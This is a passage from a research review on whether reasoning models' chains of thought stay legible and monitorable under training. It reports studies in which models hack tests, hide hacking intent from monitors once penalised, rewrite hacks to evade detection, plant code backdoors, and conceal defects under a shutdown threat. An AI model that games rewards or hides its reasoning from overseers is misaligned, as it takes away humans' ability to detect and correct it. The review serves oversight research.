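Small training experiments show that a model can write nonsense and still solve problems, without using the nonsense to solve them. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* applied GRPO to models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters that had learned by imitating R1. In some runs, the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, and added a small reward for unpredictable text. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics then held steady or rose, while the traces filled up with web-programming terms, emoji and fragments of text in half a dozen writing systems.

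One problem was to find how many weeks someone must babysit at $80 a week to buy an $800 phone after trading in an old one for $240. Between stretches of nonsense, the trace contained both steps of the calculation, "$800 - $240 = $560" and "$560 / $80 = 7 weeks". The nonsense occasionally replaced an ordinary word, such as a name or the opening of a step, but never a word needed for the calculation.

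The researchers also tried rewarding the model for moving away from its original distribution, the reverse of a KL penalty. Many of the resulting traces contain a normal, correct solution followed by hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. Punctuation added at the end increases this reward and can't interfere with the reasoning, which is already complete. At a low sampling temperature, the traces often stayed fully legible even with this reward.

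These models are not good proxies for QwQ or o3. Their final answers were garbled along with their traces, and the settings were unusual. The researchers also concluded from reading the traces that the nonsense served no purpose, but did not test this by deleting it and retraining. Still, these results show that high accuracy alongside strange text is not evidence of encoded reasoning. With longer training, models might still learn to use such tokens.

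### Measurements on newer open models

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 study that grades the newer open-weight models for human legibility, as Jose did for R1 and QwQ. The closest study is *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which measures how much traces help a weaker model, using 84,396 traces from twelve open models. This is similar to the earlier test in which GPT-2 read Llama's traces.

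Roytburg and colleagues used mathematics problems, science questions from GPQA and logic puzzles from the LSAT. They took traces that had led to correct answers and gave a small model progressively longer openings of each, up to the whole trace. After each opening, the small model could continue for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. A trace's transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy over all these openings. A trace scores high only if it helps the small model well before the end, so stating the answer in the last line isn't enough.

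The most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got 81% of the problems right but ranked eleventh out of twelve for transfer utility. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and R1 third, each with 70% accuracy. More accurate models tended to have somewhat less useful traces, with a rank correlation of -0.39. Adjusting for length hardly changed that figure, and the ranking stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues left out every opening that already contained the correct answer.

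People may still be able to read a trace that scores low, because a strong model may write clear English but skip steps that a small model needs. Gemma 3 12B came only seventh, though its traces were short, at 686 tokens on average, with little repetition or backtracking, and a person might well have preferred them.

R1's third place weakly supports the finding that it writes legibly on a working server. The small readers had only 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, so they would probably have gained little from traces full of word salad. The support is weak because Roytburg and colleagues kept only problems that all the large models had solved. Those are the easier ones, on which Jose would also have expected cleaner traces.

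### Compact notes or uncorrected drift?

People who have read many of these traces disagree about how to interpret them. Some think they are compact private notes that an informed reader could learn to follow. Others think the language drifted and nothing in training corrected it.

The best evidence that odd text is a form of notes is that context often makes it readable. In several o3 traces, "watchers" means the people who oversee the model, so the baffling phrase "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers" contains at least one word that a monitor should flag, though only someone who had seen other o3 traces would know that. The coding model's clipped sentences can be understood with even less context. The shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2's traces includes human-looking typing errors, which suggests that it comes from ordinary notes. Mixed languages can also have an innocent explanation. Sullivan and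 Koller point out that bilingual people switch between languages all the time, and they are unsure how far such switching counts as drift.

The notes explanation works much less well for o3's repeated words, since writing "disclaim" twice doesn't save space. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of odd words that it often uses, it tried letter counts and ciphers without success, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. This doesn't prove that the words are useless to o3, because a model may respond to a word in its reasoning without being able to explain it. But Jose reports that one such passage merely confused a Claude model, and that the researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research who published many of the o3 traces often couldn't tell which words mattered.

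Sullivan and Koller make the most formal case for drift. They give as an example a small Llama model's solution to a grade-school problem. The solution is in English, but it uses the cost of a dog to mean the cost of grooming the dog. A reader who takes the words literally will misunderstand the step, and a grader looking for gibberish might see nothing wrong.

They define drift as a KL divergence, averaged over questions x:

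drift(π) = E_x[ KL( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ]

P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, and π is the model's. They prove that training on a 0/1 reward for the final answer allows this quantity to grow without limit, while supervised training on a fixed dataset keeps it below some finite bound. This formalises the point that an outcome reward doesn't require readable text. The proof doesn't show how far the quantity will grow in any actual training run.

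Sullivan and Koller's most pessimistic theorem states that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. It has less to do with readability than it first appears, because their measure of drift counts answers as well as traces and grows whenever a model stops producing something that people would write. People sometimes get 17 × 23 wrong, so as a model's chance of making the same mistakes approaches zero, its drift approaches infinity, even if it sets out the schoolbook working perfectly every time. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, a model whose traces stayed human would be writing wrong traces before right answers, so the traces would have changed their meaning. Their reply leaves out the possibility that the model writes a new and correct argument in ordinary English,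 which would also count as drift.

Their experiments bear more directly on the dispute. Reinforcement learning produced more drift than supervised training when the task was new to the model, so that training could not simply draw out an existing ability. Separate runs from the same starting model on the same data also developed different ways of writing. The runs would probably resemble each other more if the odd text were just human shorthand. However, the high-temperature experiments found many of the same nonsense tokens in independent runs, which suggests that the starting model influences what kind of nonsense appears.

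The two camps also disagree about what the legible models show. In nostalgebraist's experience, o3 is the exception. Models from many other developers, some of them more capable than o3, write something much closer to ordinary English, so strange reasoning can't be necessary for high performance. A researcher who co-wrote the OpenAI and Apollo study gives the common reply that those developers may have trained on readable traces. That objection is fair, but it can be taken too far. nostalgebraist points out that the same critic cited R1 as evidence of drift when its traces seemed illegible, then credited DeepSeek's countermeasures when the traces turned out to be readable. The critic's theory can explain either result, so neither one supports it.

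The most useful evidence may come from an earlier stage of o3's training. The same co-author later obtained the release of a few traces that o3 wrote after the reinforcement learning that built its abilities but before its safety training. These traces had far fewer long runs of repeated words, but they already used terms with private meanings, and nostalgebraist still found them harder to read than those of any other model he had worked with. The co-author concludes that outcome rewards gave o3's words new meanings, while the repetition came mostly from the safety training, in which OpenAI trained directly on the text of the traces.

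## What happens when the reasoning text is itself rewarded or penalised?

Developers have reasons to train directly on the reasoning text, as OpenAI did in o3's safety training. Korbak and colleagues mention making traces shorter, keeping their steps valid, enforcing a style and removing offensive content. A company that shows traces to its users also has legal and reputational reasons to make them look safe. When a task's result is hard to check, scoring the steps gives the developer another way to supervise the model.

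A trace reward can also be designed to make the text more useful to a reader. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a second model, called a verifier, to predict the answer from the question and the trace. A reward based on that prediction would favour reasoning that the verifier can follow.

The most tempting way to reward or penalise traces is to use the monitors that already search them for plans to cheat. A developer can deduct reward whenever a monitor detects text such as "Let's hack". Developers hope this will stop the model from cheating, but the model may keep cheating without mentioning it in the trace.

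### Why a penalty can remove the sign and leave the behaviour

Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. A hack usually occurs together with a sentence in the reasoning trace that describes it, but the two are separate pieces of text, and the monitor's penalty depends on the sentence. Training with this penalty makes the hack less likely only to the extent that the model can't hack without writing the sentence.

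Suppose honest attempts at a hard coding task earn an average reward of 0.2, and hacks earn 0.9. The developer deducts 1 from the reward whenever the monitor flags a trace. The monitor flags 95% of hacks that the model announces in its trace, 10% of unannounced hacks, and no honest attempts. The average reward is then -0.05 for an announced hack and 0.8 for an unannounced one. Before training, 50% of the model's attempts are honest, 49% are announced hacks, and 1% are unannounced hacks.

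The earlier formula for ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Smaller values of β mean stronger optimisation. Treating the average reward for each kind of attempt as its fixed reward gives these figures:

| | Honest | Announced hacks | Unannounced hacks | All hacks | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
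| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% | 47% |
| β = 0.25 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 37% | 23% |
| β = 0.1 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 89% | 10% |

Hacking falls at first and then rises well above its original level, but the number of flags falls throughout. A developer who watched only the flags would think the model was steadily improving. With no monitor in the reward, the model at β = 0.1 would hack 99.9% of the time, but the monitor would flag 93% of its attempts, so the developer would know that the tests needed fixing.

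The example assumes that honest work earns less reward than hacking and that the model can hack without writing about it. If a hack needed a long written plan, penalising the plan would also penalise the hack, unless the model could write the plan in a form the monitor didn't detect.

### OpenAI's monitor in the reward

In the 2025 research that produced the "Let's hack" examples, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by exploiting the tests, and added a monitor's verdict on the reasoning trace to the reward. Light optimisation made the model more capable and better behaved, presumably because it put its attempts into real solutions instead of hacks. Under heavier optimisation, the model still hacked at a significant rate but hid its intent from the monitor.

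Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strongly optimising reasoning traces directly, because it is hard to tell when a trace has stopped revealing the model's intent. A developer that follows this advice gives up the improvement that light optimisation would have brought and must accept traces that may contain text it would not want to publish. Baker and colleagues call these drawbacks a monitorability tax.

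Korbak and colleagues, who include Baker, allow exceptions to the recommendation. They think a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and made it only slightly less monitorable. But the developer would need to measure the loss in monitorability to make that decision, and counting flags isn't enough because the number could fall through either better behaviour or concealment.

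A test in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview also suggests that the amount of pressure matters. Anthropic took records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the rate for every hack stayed above the level at which Anthropic would have treated it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the rate for about 40% of the hacks fell below that level.

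Anthropic considers the 50-attempt version unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. If a developer included such a monitor in the reward, the model would get far more than 50 attempts, although it would learn only from the monitor's scores, not its explanations.

Skaf and colleagues found in 2025 that models penalised for using specific words substitute other words. Research from September 2026 found that models easily learn to reason in an openly encoded form, but only rarely and with difficulty learn to hide reasoning inside unrelated text.

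A better reward model would not fully solve the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that sees only the text cannot distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from a plausible justification written afterwards. It describes one attempt to address this, in which the reward model also receives information about which of the language model's internal states influenced the answer.

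### Grading the output can still change the trace

Scoring only the final output still affects the reasoning trace, because a policy gradient applies the output's advantage to the trace's tokens too. Suppose a company penalises a customer service model for naming a competitor in its replies. A trace that discusses the competitor makes the name more likely to appear in the reply, so training favours traces that don't mention the competitor, even though no grader reads the traces.

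Rewarding or penalising only the output can change the trace, even if the update leaves out the trace's tokens, because the same weights write both. For example, training the model not to name competitors in its replies may also teach it not to name them in its trace. Researchers call this spillover. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes how it can happen with or without the trace's tokens in the update, and finds that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can make traces less revealing.

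Korbak and colleagues describe less direct ways that training can shape the traces. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its traces, the traces may influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings can then pass on that influence, even if it is never given the traces. Something similar can happen over several training runs when developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their tests. They fix the flaws that models write about and miss the others, so the remaining hacks are those the traces don't reveal.

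### Rewards that don't match the prompt

In these cases the reward favours outputs that avoid certain content. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied a simpler problem, in which the reward favours something other than what the prompt asks for. They trained three open models, two from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, with a method similar to GRPO. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with a reward that matched the prompt and another with a reward that didn't, using the same prompts for both.

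In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, and the mismatched reward went to responses that exceeded it. In the judging task, the model split a score between a response from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude that people had rated equally good, and the mismatched reward went to splits that favoured Gemini. In the coding task, it went to programs that passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one.

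A monitor, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, read the prompt, the intended goal and the trace, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal. The monitorability score in the table is the share of hacks the monitor caught, adjusted for hacks that would have happened anyway, multiplied by a measure of how well the monitor avoided false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The figures are averages over the three models.

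| Task | Hack rate, matching reward | Hack rate, mismatched reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the length task, the traces were mostly about how to stay within the limit, but the outputs could run to three times the limit. The judging traces rarely contained any discussion of which company's model had written a response. The monitor could check coding traces that contained a draft of the program, but in some runs the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

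A stronger monitor helped only when the trace contained relevant information. Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with the newer gpt-5.6-luna raised the average score by 0.09, but the replacement caught no more hacks in the judging task. The problem also didn't depend on the prompt directly contradicting the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score for the length task barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. The score rose for the larger OpenAI model, whose traces listed many topics to cover and so showed that the response would be long.

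A trace can help produce a behaviour without revealing it to the monitor. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the trained models to an untrained copy. The copy exceeded the word limit about as often when the traces just listed many topics as when they openly stated the goal of writing too much.

The title's claim that such rewards degrade monitorability fits some results better than others. Coding traces that shrank to a phrase clearly became less useful to an overseer. In the other tasks, the models' behaviour changed while the traces were still about the prompt. This can happen without any concealment. A preference for Gemini's style could affect the score without appearing in the trace, like the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' medical diagnoses.

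The monitor also couldn't see the outputs, which is an unusual restriction, so the experiment measures what the traces add by themselves. An overseer who could read everything would do better in the length task, where a simple word count would have caught every hack. The judging bias would be harder to spot in any single output.

The adjustment for hacks that would have happened anyway introduces another uncertainty. In the coding task, the smaller OpenAI model hacked 67% of the time with the mismatched reward and 15% of the time with the matching one. The mismatched reward therefore caused at least 78% of its hacks, since (0.67 − 0.15)/0.67 is about 0.78. The score is the share of hacks that the monitor caught, divided by 0.78.

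Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that this calculation gives only an upper bound on how many of the relevant hacks the monitor caught. They derive a lower bound as well:

max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ share of relevant hacks caught ≤ min(1, T/R)

T is the share of all hacks that the monitor caught, and R is the 0.78 from the coding example. If T were 0.30, the monitor could have caught from 10% to 39% of the hacks that the mismatched reward caused, depending on which hacks it flagged. Fu and colleagues derived the bounds for changes to a prompt, but the same arithmetic works for a change of reward. In the length and judging tasks, the models trained on the matching reward never hacked, so R is 1 and the two bounds are equal.

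### Rewarding the trace for what it reveals

If reasoning traces follow the prompt and not the reward, one remedy is to describe the reward in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt gave a language model samples from a finished training run, along with their rewards, and had it propose eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They chose the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then restarted training with the description in the prompt for half the samples, but updated the model as if it had seen only the ordinary prompt. The model learned to mention the reward in its reasoning even when the prompt didn't describe it.

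The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, and the average monitorability score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. One coding trace included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". The score rose less than the catch rate partly because it counts a program that fails every test as honest, even if the model wrote in its trace that it was trying to hack. But the monitor also raised real false alarms. In the judging task, the correct reward was described as favouring near-ties regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged properly trained models that repeated this description.

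The method makes hacking visible but does little to stop it. The average hack rate fell from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model in the length task. The developer would still have to use the traces to correct the reward.

Fu and colleagues trained models more directly to disclose what influences their answers. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for one addition, such as an extra medical finding, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose or an incentive to misstate a fact. One of their three training methods was reinforcement learning, with rewards from language models that judged the reasoning traces and the answers separately. The other two trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had received extra guidance about describing the addition.

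All three methods generally improved monitorability on twelve test tasks from a separate benchmark, by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor. Some gains depended on which bound Fu and colleagues used to calculate the score. For one small Qwen model trained to imitate its own samples, the score on logic problems with suggested answers rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound but fell by 6.22 points using the lower bound.

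These results show that rewarding the trace does not have to make it less informative. OpenAI's experiment penalised admissions of hacking, so a model that earned reward from a hack lost reward by describing it honestly. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) describe this combination as rewards in conflict. Fu and colleagues instead rewarded disclosure, which gives the model a reason to be honest. However, all the influences in their training data were additions to the prompt, which the model could learn to mention routinely. A bias that the model picked up during training, such as the preference for Gemini, adds nothing to the prompt that the model could mention.

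### When Anthropic graded traces by accident

Developers can also train on traces by accident. In the Mythos Preview risk report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. The error was confined to tasks involving graphical computer interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

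Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but says it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The report gives evidence against the model reasoning in a private code. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on the exact wording.

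A paraphrase can't reveal an omission, though, because it leaves out whatever the original left out. Also, the test was on mathematics, while most of the affected training was in other areas.

Anthropic's argument about omissions from the reasoning text relies on the network's fixed depth, which limits how sophisticated any unwritten reasoning could be. This argument would hold even if the accidental grading had made the model less willing to mention certain things. But it would not help with harmful behaviour that needs little reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that some tasks, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may need little.

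The AI safety organisation Redwood Research sees the incident mainly as evidence about Anthropic's procedures. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that a separate error had already exposed traces from Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01% of samples but near the end of training. Traces from an earlier model, Opus 4, were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood considers the incidents a good reason to trust the traces less, but the incidents alone don't show that the traces changed.

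Redwood estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by examining 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contained a trace, the chance that none of the 100 did would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A more sensitive test is to change only the trace in many recorded episodes and see whether the reward changes.

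Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that the accidents are not the main pressure on Anthropic's traces. He guesses that the company's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't sharply separate reasoning from output. They sometimes reason in the output itself, so training on outputs also affects how they reason. This would be spillover on a large scale, but Greenblatt does not test the idea.

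### When OpenAI graded traces by accident

Redwood Research praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently keeping its models' traces out of the reward. In May 2026, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company had made a similar mistake. OpenAI had scanned past runs with a system it built to detect training on traces, and found that some of the language models grading outputs had also received the traces. The models trained in the affected runs included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

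OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable difference between the rewards given by graders that could see the reasoning traces and those that couldn't. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in this measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

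OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces to see whether this changed properties such as how confident they sounded. In all but one experiment, it graded more traces than the accident had affected in any released model. The amounts of training it tested did not change these properties.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the accident probably did little harm. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that learning of the accident would otherwise have added. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect on the graders, but not a small effect on something rare and important.

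Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a dangerous goal of its own in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader had lowered the reward only then. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The average reward and the measure of monitorability would hardly change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer gives roughly a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying content. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought a case like this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

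In that case, the trace would probably still show a plan to do something harmful, so monitoring the model's actions could work much as before. But OpenAI would lose an early sign that the model had bad goals, and could pass the problem on to later models by training them on this one's outputs.

Even weak pressure is hard to dismiss because there is so much training. Redwood estimates that access to the traces could have changed up to 1% of the affected grader's verdicts without OpenAI's comparison detecting it. If the whole training run covered ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly traces lose their value. OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly answer this concern, but rare admissions of bad goals might disappear at a different rate from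 the properties OpenAI measured.

Outsiders also have to take some of the investigation on trust. OpenAI added several important facts after Redwood asked for them, but kept the scale of its training secret. The reviewer finds the report reasonable assuming OpenAI shared its evidence fairly, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming it selected the evidence to reassure readers.

Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because spillover and training on the outputs of older models may affect traces more. Anthropic reports, for example, that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. The first models in that chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

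## Can one predict which training will make the reasoning less readable?

Penalising admissions of hacking taught OpenAI's model to hide them, while Fu and colleagues' rewards for disclosure generally made traces more informative. Developers would like to know which result to expect before they train a model. In research that Google DeepMind published in 2026, Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah proposed a way to predict the result from the rewards and the task.

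### Comparing what the two rewards ask for

Kaufmann and colleagues split the total reward into an outcome reward and a trace reward. The trace reward acts on the wording of the trace, and the outcome reward acts on the computation the model uses to reach a good answer. They then ask whether text that earns a high trace reward can also describe the computation that earns a high outcome reward.

A maths teacher who marks both the answer and the written working faces much the same question.

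| Relation between the rewards | Definition | Classroom example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text with a high trace reward makes the model do computation that also improves the outcome | Marks for each valid step | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text earns a high trace reward and also describes the computation accurately | Marks for writing in capitals | No change |
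| In conflict | Text with a high trace reward cannot describe the computation that the outcome reward requires | Full marks for a copied answer, but a deduction for admitting to copying | Falls |

Kaufmann and colleagues give a reward for writing in capital letters as an example of an orthogonal reward. A model that earns this reward can still say, in capitals, that it is going to hack the tests. Baker and colleagues' penalty for announcing hacks conflicted with the outcome reward, because the tests accepted hacked code.

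That penalty would have been orthogonal if the tests had accepted only correct programs, because a model that solves the task properly loses no reward by never mentioning a cheat. The classification therefore depends on both the loopholes in the task and the wording of the trace reward. Developers would probably close any loopholes they knew about, so the framework is hardest to apply to the hacks they most need to catch.

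### Coin flips and planted flaws

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions on two tasks. In one, the model writes code with a backdoor, a deliberately planted flaw, and a monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracks a coin through a series of flips and reports which side ends up on top, and the monitor looks for reasoning about coins. They optimised models for different pairs of rewards, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which a model adapts to feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned.

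The coin task shows how a reward can make reasoning less readable even when nothing in the reward looks suspicious. Suppose a coin starts heads up, and the instructions are to flip it, leave it, flip it and flip it again. A readable trace might say that the coin is tails up after the first flip, still tails up after the second instruction, and so on. A penalty on length favours "heads, tails, tails, heads, tails" over full sentences, and "H T T H T" over that. The shortest version works just as well for the model, which needs only one symbol for each state, but it no longer mentions a coin. The letter T could stand for tails, true or a left turn, so a monitor can no longer be sure what the model is reasoning about.

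Every symbol in this invented trace still accurately records the coin's state, and anyone who can see the question could decode it in seconds. In the backdoor task, by contrast, a trace reward that discourages talk of the backdoor favours leaving out the information the monitor needs, and a reader can't recover that information with certainty, however much context they have. Both rewards count as in conflict, but the damage from the reward in the coin example depends much more on what else the overseer can see.

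Kaufmann and colleagues also found that in-conflict rewards were significantly harder to optimise than the others. They attribute this to language models' strong tendency to write down the critical steps of a hard problem, which takes a lot of optimisation pressure to overcome. This could explain why penalising revealing traces produced no concealment in some earlier experiments.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* provides an extreme case. It trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers and another for working that did not look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how illegible each trace was, from 0 to 1. One version of the reward, for outputs in the right format, was:

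reward = 0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)

Completely illegible text with a wrong answer received a reward of 1.5, readable working with a right answer received 0.5, and illegible text with a right answer received 2.5. The model ended up writing nonsense that hardly changed from one problem to the next, including "We using these provided the are has makes". Another version multiplied the whole reward by correctness, so nonsense with a wrong answer received zero, and the model kept its working readable.

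No run produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 training steps and a billion generated tokens. With a weaker grader, the model satisfied both rewards by writing a long passage of nonsense followed by an ordinary solution. The stronger grader prevented this by rating only the lines most like mathematics. An in-conflict reward can therefore leave the reasoning unchanged, because the model may forgo one of the two rewards.

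Models seem to learn to leave out a fact more easily than to disguise all their working, which requires a new way of writing. A model that leaves out one fact can still write ordinary English. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass the visible tests for short Python problems while evading a monitor that read its traces. In the version they selected for further study, 86.3% of the programs were hacks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. They chose that version because it concealed its failures, so these figures show that such concealment can happen but don't show how common it is.

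### Length pressure on a larger model

Anwar and colleagues also measured the effect of a length penalty on gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than those in most such experiments. They trained it for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions, with a penalty that depended on the answer being correct. A judge model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two, so a trace with 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage would get 3.46.

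| Test | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell on every test, most of all on the questions closest to those used in training. But even on GPQA-Diamond, where the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, it fell by less than a tenth. This suggests that moderate pressure on length makes reasoning somewhat less readable without turning it into anything like a private code. The scores were still falling at 200 steps, so longer training might reduce readability further.

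A separate test suggests that the penalty did more than remove text that had no effect on the answer. Anwar and colleagues had the model continue from longer and longer openings of each trace, and counted a stretch of reasoning as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the penalty had mostly cut inconsequential sentences, the consequential share of the remaining text should have risen. It went from 29.0% to 26.4%, a difference within the margins of error.

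They then trained the shortened model again, rewarding traces that made its own output easier to predict. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the saving in length. The earlier training had therefore missed text that was nearly as short and easier to follow. The framework is used to judge whether text with a high trace reward can describe the computation. Even if such text exists, training may not find it, because a length penalty gives a model no reason to prefer the clearer of two equally short traces.

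### Drift without a trace reward

In their framework, Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the model's reasoning starts out transparent and that the computation that matters takes place in the trace. They don't assume that traces are always faithful, and they leave aside cases where a model can do the important computation without writing it out.

Neither assumption covers training without a trace reward. Taken literally, the definitions would class this case as orthogonal, since every text trivially satisfies an absent reward, so monitorability should stay the same. The formula for ideal training with a KL penalty gives this prediction some support, because under it training doesn't change the relative odds of two equally rewarded traces.

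The evidence from large models fits this account less well. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correctness and format, but its traces came to mix languages. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found illegible text in QwQ, another model trained on outcomes. Implicit rewards on the trace may explain some cases, since a limit on response length, for example, works like a length penalty. But even when a developer finds no conflict between the rewards, the reasoning may become unreadable for other reasons.

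A model can learn to disguise its reasoning without reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which gpt-oss-120b was trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor caught it. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and training did not reward or penalize the traces. The model still denied the defect in 56% of conversations about a faulty product, and a monitor that read the traces caught only 40% of those denials.

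### Temperature, KL and length in small models

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a January 2026 project from the SPAR research programme, produced the small models described earlier, which wrote stretches of nonsense and still solved problems. It also compared training settings, and the results show which settings affected readability.

Sampling temperature had the largest effect on readability. If one token is 1,000 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only 100 times as likely at 1.5. The vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens, so at 1.5 the model samples one fairly often. If the answer is still correct, the reward reinforces the unlikely token too.

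On grade-school problems, the nonsense appeared when the researchers combined a temperature of 1.5 with the bonus for unpredictable text. They saw little or none at 1.3 or without the bonus. On a larger, more varied set of problems, nonsense appeared at 1.5 even without the bonus, after training on up to about 64,000 problems. It persisted when the researchers sampled from the trained model at a temperature of 1, so the model had learned to write it. In one trace about planting walnut trees, a sentence starts with a Chinese word where "Next" would have fitted, but the addition is correct and in English.

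Temperature isn't a reward, so a comparison of rewards would miss this cause of drift altogether.

The researchers ran the KL experiments with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, using the KL term as a penalty in some runs and a reward in others. The reward produced the tails of repeated punctuation described earlier, but a model trained with a reward weight of 0.05 and a sampling temperature of 0.3 stayed fully legible after two passes through GSM8K. Unlikely tokens hardly ever appear at that temperature, so the reward has little unusual text to reinforce. Whether a reward changes the text therefore depends on what the model samples as well as on what the reward favours.

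The researchers also measured whether a model could leave the word "determine" out of its trace when told to, as a rough sign of whether it could hide a step deliberately. Including the KL term in both the reward and the training loss made the models slightly more accurate than including it in the loss alone, but worse at following this instruction.

The length experiments were meant to produce compressed reasoning that was useful but unreadable to people, and they mostly failed. A seven-billion-parameter model was given a target number of tokens and lost reward for going over or under it. After training on 8,000 problems with targets of 10 or 500 tokens, the model wrote about 270 tokens when the target was 10. It got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. With the longer target, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space.

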